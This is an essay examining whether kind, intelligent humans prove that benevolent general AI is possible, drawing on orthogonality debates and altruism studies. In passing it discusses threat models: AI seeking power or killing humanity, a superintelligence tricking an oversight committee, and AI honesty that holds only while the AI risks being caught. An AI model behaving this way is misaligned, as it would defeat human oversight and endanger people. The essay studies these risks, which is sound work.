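# Humans as existence proofs for benevolent general intelligence

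## What is the argument from kind and intelligent humans?

The argument from kind and intelligent humans is used in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) pursue goals that people would endorse. It starts from the fact that some people are very capable and also care about others. Proponents infer that intelligence and good values are compatible, and that engineers could in principle build a machine with both. This is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by producing an instance of it, called the witness. Here the witness is a person who is both intelligent and kind.

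The argument is part of a long-running disagreement about what very capable AI would be like. Steven Byrnes, who draws on neuroscience in his AI safety research, describes the two camps in *6 Reasons Why "Alignment-Is-Hard" Discourse Seems Alien to Human Intuitions* (2025). One expects future AIs to seek power and pursue their aims ruthlessly. The other replies that humans plainly do not always behave like that, and neither do today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Byrnes expects ruthless AI, but he concedes that his camp needs to explain what about human brains so often makes people behave differently, and he finds most existing explanations wrong or vague.

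An everyday version of the argument starts with a button that would kill every human being and give whoever pressed it some large personal benefit. Most people presumably wouldn't press it. Nobody designed them to be that way, and evolution and culture were not directed at that result. Does their restraint show that people could build a general intelligence that cares?

Even some of the most pessimistic writers on AI accept something close to the premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. But they also think a supermajority of people alive today would press a button for "not everyone dies" if the alternative were the death of all life on Earth, as they write in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). This is an easier test than one that also offers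 a bribe for choosing the other way.

In the bribed version, a person might refuse to press the button out of self-interest, because people depend on other people. Suppose instead that everyone else dies just after the presser's own natural death, and the presser gets a splendid life in return. Someone who still refuses probably does care about others. Even if only one person in twenty would press, and twenty AIs resembled twenty people picked at random, the chance that at least one of the AIs would press is about 64 percent. That would be a terrible safety record, but the existence proof needs only one person who would refuse for the right reason. Refusing to press is also a low standard for benevolence, since plenty of people in history who would never have killed everyone might have pressed a button that killed only their enemies.

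### Intelligence, goals and kindness

General intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many different and unfamiliar situations. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong defines AI similarly in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), and adds that "efficiency" might be a better word, since what matters is whether an agent achieves its goals, not how it works internally. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every domain. Armstrong describes a superhuman AI as one that would do the best research, write the most successful novels and run companies better than anyone else.

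A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Many parents have their children's happiness as a final goal, whereas most people want money for what it buys. Benevolence, or kindness, is having the good of others as a final goal and acting on it. A person who treats colleagues well only because she needs their votes is not benevolent in this sense, and neither is an AI that would treat people well only while it needed them.

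In an exchange with Soares reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that an AI might keep humanity alive even if it spent only a trillionth of its resources on kindness. He asks what share of its resources an agent would spend on helping whatever weak creatures happen to exist get what they want, and he thinks humans would collectively spend far more than a millionth. Since humans are the only smart minds we can examine, and they are somewhat kind, he finds it odd to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

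Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense at all. He suspects that if people met a young alien species, they would not simply grant its wishes but would try to teach it the meaning of friendship, steering it toward their own values. He also thinks that there are many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of a weaker creature, and that most would go badly for it. For instance, an AI might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful wishers would come out alive and well. Soares does not deny that people care about others, but his reply implies that "some humans are kind" can be true on one definition and false on another, and that the definition that makes it true may not be the one that would keep people safe.

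### The orthogonality thesis

The standard account of how intelligence relates to goals is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It claims that intelligence and final goals can vary freely, so that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". Bostrom pictures the two as axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and such skill can serve any end.

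His deliberately odd examples include an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and others that calculate digits of pi forever or make as many paperclips as possible. Even a brilliant sand-counting AI would have no reason to change its goal. To count more sand, it has to know about beaches, tides and perhaps the politics of the Philippines, but it never has to work out whether sand is worth counting.

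Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent agent might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also leaves open whether objective moral facts exist. Even if they do, and even if anyone who fully grasped them would feel bound by them, he thinks an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to fully grasp them.

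People usually cite the orthogonality thesis to warn that nobody can assume a sufficiently clever AI will turn out good. That warning is correct, but the thesis also allows for intelligent agents that are kind. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, states that some possible AIs would make paperclips and others would be nice. Its practical conclusions are that it is possible to build a nice AI, and also possible to try and fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord.

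A kind genius therefore has one of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows, so she is not a counterexample to it. She does count against the view that any AI will end up pursuing only its own survival, whatever its makers do. Arbital lists this view among the positions that orthogonality denies. If someone holds it because they think intelligence as such leads to selfishness, one unselfish and intelligent person is enough to refute them.

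The orthogonality thesis treats good and bad goals alike only in holding that both are possible. In a footnote, Bostrom warns that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal that respects humans, even for someone who knew how to make the intelligence. He thinks it would be easier to create an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values. From the opposite direction, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to a defence of orthogonality that addresses only an extreme opponent, who holds that all superintelligences designed by humans would share a small set of goals. Refuting that opponent does not rule out the milder view that many goals are possible but some are much likelier than others. Neither Bostrom's graph nor the existence of a single kind person can establish how likely kind agents are.

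### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument has four steps.

1. Some people are both generally intelligent and benevolent.
2. So general intelligence and benevolence can occur together in one mind.
3. So they can occur together in a machine.
4. So they can occur together in a machine far more intelligent than any person.

The opening claim is empirical, and not everyone describes people so generously. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 conference abstract, treats getting self-interested humans to act in ways that are good for others as the basic alignment problem of human societies. If that were the whole explanation, most good behavior would come from the rules and expectations around people rather than from their final goals, and the existence proof would be a well-run society rather than a kind person. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation for everyone, and the proof needs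 only one exception. Since whatever exists is possible, one such person is enough to show that benevolent general intelligence is possible.

Extending the argument from people to machines requires the extra premise that combining kindness with intelligence doesn't depend on living tissue. This premise is easiest to accept for whole brain emulation, a still hypothetical technology that would create a digital copy of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Bostrom notes that such a copy might inherit the original's motives, and Armstrong goes further, arguing that an AI could have any goal that some human has had. Still, the claim that a kind machine could exist is weaker than the claim that engineers could build one, and people who worry about AI want to know whether the second is true.

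The last step depends on kindness surviving a large increase in intelligence. Bostrom thinks an emulation might keep some of its human motives after enhancement, but he urges caution because its values could become corrupted during copying, later operation or enhancement.

Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, can reach the argument's last step, that a benevolent superintelligence is possible, without considering humans. But humans also provide evidence about how minds come to exist, while the thesis only concerns which minds could exist. Each kind adult developed from an infant into someone who cares about others, through a process that has run billions of times, with mixed results and no engineer in charge.

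### Two recent versions

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope build on this in *Humans Provide an Untapped Wealth of Evidence About Alignment* (2022). They imagine an alien who leaves behind billions of trained "protein computers", which represent people. The computers are intelligent, and some of them share our values. Turner and Pope conclude that some mechanism must give intelligent minds such values, and that researchers can study it. The story makes people seem unfamiliar. An alignment researcher who found a warehouse of such computers would presumably want to know at once how they were trained, but the same researcher sees people every day and overlooks the question of how they came to have their values.

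Their conclusion is stronger than bare possibility, since it gives researchers a mechanism to look for, but it doesn't show that engineers can copy that mechanism. The argument may also be circular, because it is unsurprising that humans have human values. Christiano answers this objection in the case of kindness. He points out that any creature that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, so the question does not depend on human tastes in the way that "will the AI like art?" would.

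The other version concludes that a sufficiently human-like AI is no worse a bet than humanity. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes reasons that if humans can act in ways that eventually lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. If humans can't, the outlook is hopeless whatever anyone builds.

Byrnes has in mind an AI that learns roughly the way the brain does. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes his picture of the brain as two interacting parts. A learning subsystem picks up almost anything from experience, while a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and rewards that shape what it learns. In such an AI, programmers would write the steering part as a reward function, the code that scores what happens as good or bad. Human inborn drives lead to compassion and helpfulness, among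 much else. Byrnes wants to find out how, and then write something related into the code.

Byrnes does not want to copy human drives wholesale, because they come with teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking, and have only ever operated in human bodies and cultures, at human speed. He also does not offer the conditional as reassurance. He thinks human extinction is the probable result in the scenario he is planning for, where several groups learn to build brain-like AI within a year or two of each other. The human example gives him a starting point, and he sees few others.

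The main difficulty in the conditional is what counts as "sufficiently human-like". When humans bring about something good, they do it as a crowd of rough equals who argue, obstruct one another and die. An AI could have a kind person's drives without being in those circumstances. If the circumstances help produce good outcomes, as *Alignment is social* implies, then an AI would have to resemble people in its circumstances as well as its motives.

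### Where the human example may stop short

No human is superintelligent, so kind and intelligent humans are much better evidence that machines of roughly human ability can be benevolent than that far more capable machines can be. The only support for the latter claim is extrapolation or the orthogonality thesis itself.

Human kindness also has a particular history. Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as a glorious accident of primate evolution and later culture, one that an AI with a different origin is unlikely to repeat. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise contrasts AI programs with living things, which acquired their own values through evolution and through having to keep themselves alive. Someone can accept this and still think that a machine might become kind in another way, but the human case does not show how.

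Finally, power changes people. Byrnes worries that honesty and helpfulness may depend on some slim chance of getting caught, which an AI much more powerful than everyone around it would not face. The button question does little to settle that worry because it is about a person with ordinary habits who gets enormous power for a single moment, rather than someone who holds it for years.

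## What does one kind and intelligent person prove?

The claim "no intelligent mind is kind" covers every possible intelligent mind, so one kind physicist is enough to refute it. More kind physicists would not refute it any further. Her existence doesn't show how many other intelligent minds are kind, since she could be typical or the only one.

People sometimes argue that a type of mind is possible without giving an example. Arbital does this by counting possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, and therefore that many chances for "some mind has this property" to be true. The entry admits that this argument works equally well for any property. A skeptic could use it to argue for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, which might exist somewhere but might also be feeble, defective or very unlikely ever to arise. The kind physicist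 avoids this objection because she already exists, and her kindness hasn't stopped her from doing physics.

How far does she take the argument, though? "Benevolent general intelligence is possible" can mean at least five things, which I list here from weakest to strongest:

1. A mind of roughly human intelligence can be benevolent.
2. People can build a machine of roughly human intelligence that is benevolent.
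3. A superintelligence can be benevolent.
4. The advanced AIs that people actually build will probably be benevolent.
5. Those AIs will be benevolent so dependably that everyone can stake their lives on it.

By herself, the physicist proves only that a mind of human intelligence can be benevolent. The claims on the list about building a machine and about superintelligence need extra premises. The last two claims are about how often something happens, which a single case can't establish.

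### From a person to a machine

Armstrong tries to supply the extra premises. He defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis, that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't hopelessly complicated and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He treats whether humans could build such agents as a separate question, and thinks his arguments there make the thesis more likely but don't prove it.

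To defend the claim about existence, he takes some goal, G, and lists what a person must believe in order to deny that a highly capable agent could have it:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
- A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years to do it.
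- A well-resourced human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so. (Here the society itself counts as the algorithm.)
- No alien society could do so either.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning, in which a system comes to repeat whatever earns it reward, could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressures could produce such an agent.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, especially the one about a human society, which he thinks contradicts everything known about human nature. But most of them follow from the opening denial, and someone who held that denial could accept the rest. If G is making paperclips, Armstrong has to rely on the list sounding implausible, but if G is the good of others, he can point to agents with that goal that evolution has already produced, at least at the human level of ability.

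His main argument that humans could build such agents relies on what he calls the span of human motivations. He thinks that if people can program a human-level AI at all, they can build one with a goal similar to any that a human has ever had. This follows directly if the AI is a whole brain emulation. For other designs, he points out that evolution produced humans, so an artificial version of it could presumably produce something humanlike. He also expects human goals to be the easiest to implement, because they are the easiest for people to understand.

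That last reason is doubtful. People can recognize kindness without being able to specify it, and Bostrom's warning that a logically possible goal may still be hard to give to an AI applies here. Arbital therefore treats "value loadability" as a separate claim, which is that at least one feasible way of developing advanced AI leaves the developers free to choose its goal. The existence of kind people does not establish this, because nobody chose their final goals for them, although parents try to, with mixed results.

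Some AI designs may be unable to hold a kind goal. Arbital's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to make AIXI-tl care about creating diamonds in the outside world, let alone about a person's welfare. Arbital also reports Paul Christiano's worry that human-friendly goals might be among those that can't remain stable in powerful AIs, perhaps because trainers can only properly supervise goals about what an AI senses. Christiano did not think this was the most likely outcome. But if it were true, engineers would have no way to make a kind AI, even though kind people exist and kind AIs would be possible in principle.

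### The same proof works for cruelty

The human motivations Armstrong lists are not all kind. He mentions religious saints and firefighters, but also serial killers and the many people who used to enjoy public executions. Among scientists, he describes Darwin as very humanitarian and Newton as vindictive. His examples of evil behavior include Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who mailed bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons program.

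If one saint shows that an AI could be saintly, one intelligent murderer shows that an AI could be murderous. Armstrong's suggestions for pushing goals beyond the human range also apply to both good and bad goals. Designers could reward an AI modeled on a saint for ever more saintly behavior, or one modeled on a sadist for ever more sadistic behavior. More speculatively, he imagines taking a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in poor countries and replacing "saving lives" with "maximizing the number of paperclips".

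A single kind and intelligent person disproves the claim that intelligence always makes a mind ruthless. This doesn't show that intelligence always makes a mind good, since there are also intelligent murderers. If both are possible, something besides intelligence must make the difference, and AI developers need to find out what it is.

### From human level to superintelligence

Armstrong admits that his thesis seems most vulnerable for superintelligence. Some process, perhaps directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, would have to produce such an AI, and that process might never produce one with certain goals. He considers two ways the thesis could fail: "convergence", where every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals, and the weaker "incompleteness", where there would be large categories of goals that none of them could have.

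Armstrong has a good argument against convergence. He imagines a designer who knows how to build a superintelligence and wants it to share the designer's unusual goal. The designer has heard of convergence and does everything possible to prevent it. If convergence is true, this designer must fail, and so must nearly every other designer with nearly every other goal. Armstrong concedes that the argument is weaker against incompleteness, since it is more plausible that some types of goal are unreachable. For anyone hoping for a kind superintelligence, incompleteness is the bigger worry, because kindness could be unreachable even if many other goals are not.

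Armstrong also argues more directly from a kind person to a kind superintelligence. Suppose people could build an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. He connects it to a human-level AI that has goal G. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then picks the action that best achieves G. Together, the two form a superintelligence with goal G. If the human-level AI were an emulation of the kind physicist, the combination would be a benevolent superintelligence.

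This design is attractive because the physicist never becomes smarter, so nobody has to show that she would stay kind if she did. She would still have to think of the right questions, understand the answers, and stay kind while holding enormous power. Armstrong also describes a committee of human-level AIs that checks everything a superintelligence does. He accepts that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick or seduce any such committee.

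### Possible is not probable

We can't infer from any of this how likely a kind AI is. Critics have long complained that people who write about AI risk slide from "possible" to "probable". Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, worried that people might defend a "true-but-useless" version of orthogonality, then rely on a "useful-but-implausible" one without noticing the switch. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adopts only the modest reading, that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or have an intrinsic aversion to power. That lack of a guarantee is compatible with either a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of disaster.

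Both optimists and pessimists can mistake what is possible for what is likely. An optimist does this by concluding from one clever and kind grandmother that AI will probably be fine, and a pessimist by going from "an AI could want anything" to "an AI will almost certainly want something terrible".

The odds depend on how AIs come to exist, and nobody is going to pick their goals at random from all the possible ones. Armstrong expects a specific team to use specific methods to aim at a narrow target, which it may miss. Competition could also matter. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, grants that strange minds are logically possible, but argues that when agents have to survive, improve themselves and compete, the goals with an advantage are those that naturally lead an agent to become more intelligent and keep its options open. If there is a final winner,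 the essay predicts that it will be the pursuit of intelligence itself, rather than human morality or paperclips. That may be wrong, but the existence of a kind person would not refute it, because the essay is about which minds would win out.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a related gap in the argument that AIs will seek power. Showing that power would help agents with many different goals doesn't show that they are likely to pursue it, or the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity for good. Thorstad gives himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

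One scrupulous philosopher is enough to show that an agent can have a use for something and still refuse to take it, but not that an AI would have similar scruples. Thorstad thinks that those who predict catastrophe have to show that AIs would lack them, which seems fair. Anyone who predicts safety because humans have scruples also has to show that AIs would share them.

### Nine hundred kind people and a million copies

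Suppose that, instead of considering one person, a researcher picks 1,000 people at random and somehow establishes that 900 of them are kind. The usual statistics then put the share of kind people at 90 percent, give or take about two points. This is a good estimate for humans, but it doesn't apply to AI designs, because the researcher sampled from a population that contained none.

The 1,000 people are also much more alike than they seem. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their brains were nearly identical, and they are close together in the space of all possible minds. Their personalities seem vastly different to us because we are used to comparing people with each other. So if the question is how often a process that produces general intelligence also produces kindness, all 1,000 people arguably count as a single trial. One success in one trial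 tells us very little, since it would happen one time in 20 even if the true rate were only 5 percent.

Humans are not a random sample of intelligent species. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats human evolution as a spectacular alignment success, but it acknowledges an observational selection effect, since we wouldn't be here if the evolution of intelligent brains had failed too often. The same may be true of kindness. If a species must be fairly kind before it can have philosophers, then any species with philosophers will find kindness in itself, however rare kindness is elsewhere.

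Suppose that a company trains one AI model, with a 90 percent chance that it turns out kind, and runs a million copies. If training settles whether the model is kind, the copies will all be kind or all be unkind, so there is a 10 percent chance of a million unkind AIs with no kind ones to oppose them. If the company instead trained a million models independently, each with the same chance of being kind, it could expect about 900,000 kind AIs and 100,000 unkind ones. The average number of kind AIs is the same in both cases, but the danger is very different. Armstrong remarks in a footnote that if people built an AI with a niche goal and copied it millions of times, the goal would no longer be niche.

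The copies would still show how one design behaves in many situations, since they would work for different people on different tasks, but they would reveal much less about the next design. Showing that AI designs are dependably kind would take many independent designs, and even 1,000 kind ones would be compatible with a failure rate of about three in a thousand. The human sample doesn't help show this either, because 100 of the 1,000 people were not kind.

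### Does "intelligence" mean the same thing throughout?

An argument can also fail because a word changes meaning partway through. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this happens in the standard argument for AI risk. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it must mean general intelligence, which for them includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. In the second, it must mean merely instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has been given.

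Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, whereas the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that an AI that could escape human control would have to think like the general, and they ask why it wouldn't then question its own goal. Their example is a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. On the standard picture, it could work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that it could reason this far but never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

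Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that all intelligence can be seen as instrumental. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would judge "better" by the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing goals is nearly always a mistake. (An exception is when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer changes its goal.) The Go-playing AI could likewise consider whether killing everyone is bad and reject the claim as false, as an intelligent person rejects the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

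Häggström's reply assumes that no moral truth would force the AI to change its mind. He calls the alternative the "Moral Realism Tall Order", in which objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them has to act on them. If all three hold, most of his reply fails. He is skeptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that part of his reasoning is somewhat circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He also credits Armstrong with pointing out a middle possibility, that an AI that revised its goals could settle on any of several final ones. Developers would then have to start it off near a good one.

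In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion in which Müller and Cannon's side answered critics, one commenter cited Hitler, a Buddhist seeking nirvana and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. All were generally intelligent, yet they pursued very different goals for years, so general intelligence doesn't always lead to the same goals, let alone good ones. Another commenter noted that a counterexample defeats a claim about *all* minds, but Müller and Cannon may be making a claim about what is typical. A single person, whether Hitler or the kind physicist, doesn't show what is typical.

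At the human level, the argument from kind humans doesn't have the same problem with "intelligence". The physicist can work out how to win a grant and can also ask whether the research is worth doing, so she is intelligent in both senses, and she is kind. The problem does arise with "a machine far more intelligent than any person". If only its instrumental skill is greater, the machine may lack the capacity for reflection that helped to make her kind. If it is also much better at reflection, it will examine its values far more thoroughly than she has examined hers, and we can't tell from her example what would be left of them.

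Defining intelligence to include reasonable goals would not help. Arbital points out that if an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, it makes no practical difference whether anyone calls it intelligent. And if intelligence included kindness by definition, the physicist would no longer be evidence that the two can go together.

The word "goal" may be harder to apply here than "intelligence". Häggström suggests that people change their goals so easily because they are confused about what their final goals are, and he leaves open whether they have any. His paperclip maximizer judges everything by one fixed standard. The physicist cares about other people, but she also cares about her career and her children, and the balance shifts from year to year. If that is too loose to count as having a final goal, she is not an example of an intelligent agent with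 a benevolent final goal. An AI with the single fixed goal of helping others would be unlike any mind people have encountered.

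## Are intelligent people in fact kind?

The existence proof requires a person who is intelligent and who cares about others for their own sake. Helpful people are easy to find, but they may help in order to win thanks, avoid blame or relieve an unpleasant feeling. If every kind act were self-interested in some way, no human could serve as the example the argument needs.

Even if some people really are kind, their intelligence may have nothing to do with it. Armstrong's examples of clever saints and clever murderers show that intelligent people can be kind or cruel, but not whether people tend to be kinder the more intelligent they are. If they do, humans might be evidence that very intelligent machines would tend to be kind, not only that they could be.

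### Helping when it is easy to walk away

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career testing whether people help others only to make themselves feel better. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and people can stop that feeling either by helping or by leaving. As In-Mind's *Altruism* explains, people who only want relief should help less when leaving is easy. People who want the suffering to end should help just as much, because leaving does nothing for the sufferer.

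In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 women students each watched a young woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks. (Elaine was acting.) Half of the students expected to watch only the first two rounds, so they could easily escape, while the rest expected to watch to the end. To vary how much the students felt for Elaine, the researchers led half of them to believe that she shared their values and interests. When Elaine began to look very distressed, the experimenter asked whether the student would take her place.

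Of the students who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64 percent volunteered if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18 percent did if they could leave. Of those who thought she was like them, 82 percent volunteered if they would otherwise have to keep watching and 91 percent if they could leave. Each of the four groups had only 11 students, so the gap between 82 and 91 percent is one student. The drop from 64 to 18 percent is much larger, and there was no such drop among the students who thought Elaine was like them. In-Mind reports more than half a dozen experiments that used the same logic.

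The best egoistic reply is that a student who felt for Elaine might expect to feel guilty all evening if she left, and take the shocks to avoid that. Making it easy to leave doesn't exclude this motive. Or she might help because she looks forward to sharing Elaine's relief. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) tested this by letting some potential helpers expect news of the other person's improvement, while others expected none. If they were helping for the sake of the good news, those who expected none should have been less willing to help. That experiment and two related ones all failed to find the pattern this explanation predicts.

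A third reply, from the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues, is that people who feel empathy see part of themselves in the other person, so helping her is partly helping themselves. This fits an experiment that created empathy by making Elaine seem similar to the participants. But the helper still gets the shocks, which makes this an odd kind of selfishness.

### Lost wallets

Unlike Batson's students, the people tested in *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) didn't know they were being studied. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, the assistant claimed to have found the wallet on the street, asked an employee at the counter to take care of it, and left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent cases that held a key,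 a grocery list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then waited 100 days to see who would write to the owner.

Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Employees in those three countries reported 46 percent of the wallets with no money, 61 percent of those with the small sum and 72 percent of those with the large one.

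When the researchers asked 299 people to predict the American results, the average guess was 73 percent for an empty wallet and 55 percent for one with $94.15. Leading academic economists came somewhat closer, predicting 69 and 66 percent, but both groups, on average, wrongly expected a lower rate for the wallet with money.

The researchers found little evidence that self-interest explained why employees returned fuller wallets more often. Security cameras, the presence of other people and differences between American states' lost-property laws could all have affected employees' fear of getting caught, but none of them explained the pattern. Employees didn't generally keep the cash either, since more than 98 percent of the money was still there in a sample of returned wallets that the researchers collected. Nor did people in surveys expect a bigger reward for returning a fuller wallet. Ethics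 Unwrapped's *Lost Wallet Found Honesty* points out that the assistant had just set an example of honesty, which the employee may have copied. That could have raised the return rates overall, but it can't explain the differences between wallets, because the assistants behaved the same way with all of them.

Concern for self-image is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In surveys, people said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it had more money in it. So the employees who returned the fuller wallets may have done so because they didn't want to think of themselves as thieves, which is not the same as caring about the owner.

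The best evidence of kindness in the study comes from the key, which is useless to whoever finds it but valuable to its owner. In the same three countries, employees were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report wallets without a key, even though survey respondents didn't reliably feel that keeping a wallet with a key was more like stealing. The obvious explanation is that some employees thought about a person locked out of his home. This kindness took little effort, since writing an email takes a minute or two, and it was far from universal, with countries' average reporting rates ranging from 14 to 76 percent.

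### From a few dollars to a kidney

Economists often measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player, who has no say. A selfish player would give nothing. In a 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred such experiments, Christoph Engel found that dictators gave away about 28 percent on average, although more than a third gave nothing.

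Anonymity means that the recipient can't return the favor, but the game itself may prompt people to give. A player who has just received free money, and whose only decision is how much to share, can easily guess what a decent person would do. Some experimenters added an option to take money from the other player, which Engel reported made no significant difference. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked his results and found most of them robust, but they found that the option to take has a substantial effect, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications. If people gave only because they cared about the recipient, an option to take his money shouldn't make them less generous, so gifts in dictator games are weak evidence of kindness.

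Donating a kidney to a stranger, as 258 Americans did in 2017, is much harder to explain as good manners. The psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues at Georgetown University have studied such donors for years. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* describes an early study in which they scanned the brains of 19 donors and 20 other people as they looked at photographs of faces. The donors had more activity in the right amygdala, a region involved in emotion, when the faces were fearful.

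That was a small sample. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, a study that Marsh also worked on, compared 347 unusually altruistic people with 207 controls. The altruists included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, as well as people who had given a kidney to someone they chose, liver and bone marrow donors, humanitarian aid workers and people who had won medals for risking their lives to save someone. Five of the six groups scored higher than the controls on "honesty-humility", a personality trait that roughly measures unwillingness to gain at other people's expense. (The exception was the liver donors, of whom there were only 12.)

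Some of the participants also made choices between keeping money and giving it to someone else. They first imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a spouse or best friend at number 1 to a mere acquaintance at number 100. Most people will give up less for someone further down the list, and the researchers described the decline with the formula

v = V₀ / (1 + kN),

where v is the amount a person would give up for number N on the list, V₀ is the starting amount, and k measures how quickly generosity fades. Suppose that V₀ is $85. If k is 0.06, the person would give up about $12 for number 100, and if k is a quarter of that, about $34. A gap of roughly this size separated the controls from the people who had given a kidney to a stranger.

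The altruists are also relevant to Batson's question. Four of the groups, including the people who had given kidneys to strangers, scored lower than controls on a measure of how upset people get in emergencies. We would expect them to score higher if they helped mainly to relieve their own distress.

An egoist could still say that donors want admiration, or a feeling that their lives have meaning. The recipient's anonymity doesn't rule out a desire for admiration, because the donor's friends and family will probably know about the donation. Donors may also answer questionnaires generously because giving away a kidney has led them to think of themselves as generous. Rhoads and colleagues reply that donors tend to describe themselves as ordinary and did not rate their own concern for others unusually highly. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* also found that kidney donors and controls rated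 their own empathy about equally. Donors who wanted to look good would presumably have rated theirs higher.

None of these studies rules out every selfish motive. But explaining all of them by selfishness requires a different motive for each, such as guilt about Elaine, an unexplained interest in a stranger's key, and a desire for admiration strong enough to make surgery worthwhile. It is simpler to suppose that some people care about others. The pleasure they get from helping doesn't show that they are selfish, because a stranger's recovery would not please someone who didn't already want the stranger to recover.

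### Are more intelligent people more generous?

In Rhoads and colleagues' study, the people who had done the most for others were not obviously the most intelligent. About 73 percent had been to college, compared with 88 percent of the controls. Everyone also took a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to check an answer that seems right but is wrong. Scores on this test were not among the measures that best distinguished altruists from controls. The controls had volunteered for research and may have been unusually well educated, so these results don't show that altruists are less intelligent than average. They do suggest that intelligence is not the main reason someone gives a kidney to a stranger.

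The best data on ordinary good deeds come from Sweden, where nearly all men born between 1951 and 1979 took an intelligence test for military service at 18 or 19. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) compared the scores of more than 1.2 million men with official records of what they did decades later. Tax records listed gifts of at least 200 kronor (about $20) to major charities. Other records showed who voted in the 2009 European Parliament election and who owned cars that ran on cleaner fuels.

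With each additional standard deviation of intelligence, or about 15 IQ points, a man was roughly 40 percent more likely to have given to charity, 30 percent more likely to have voted and 14 percent more likely to live in a household with a cleaner car. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest. The 40 percent increase in giving amounts to about 7 percentage points, which implies that only about 17 percent of the men made a gift that the register recorded.

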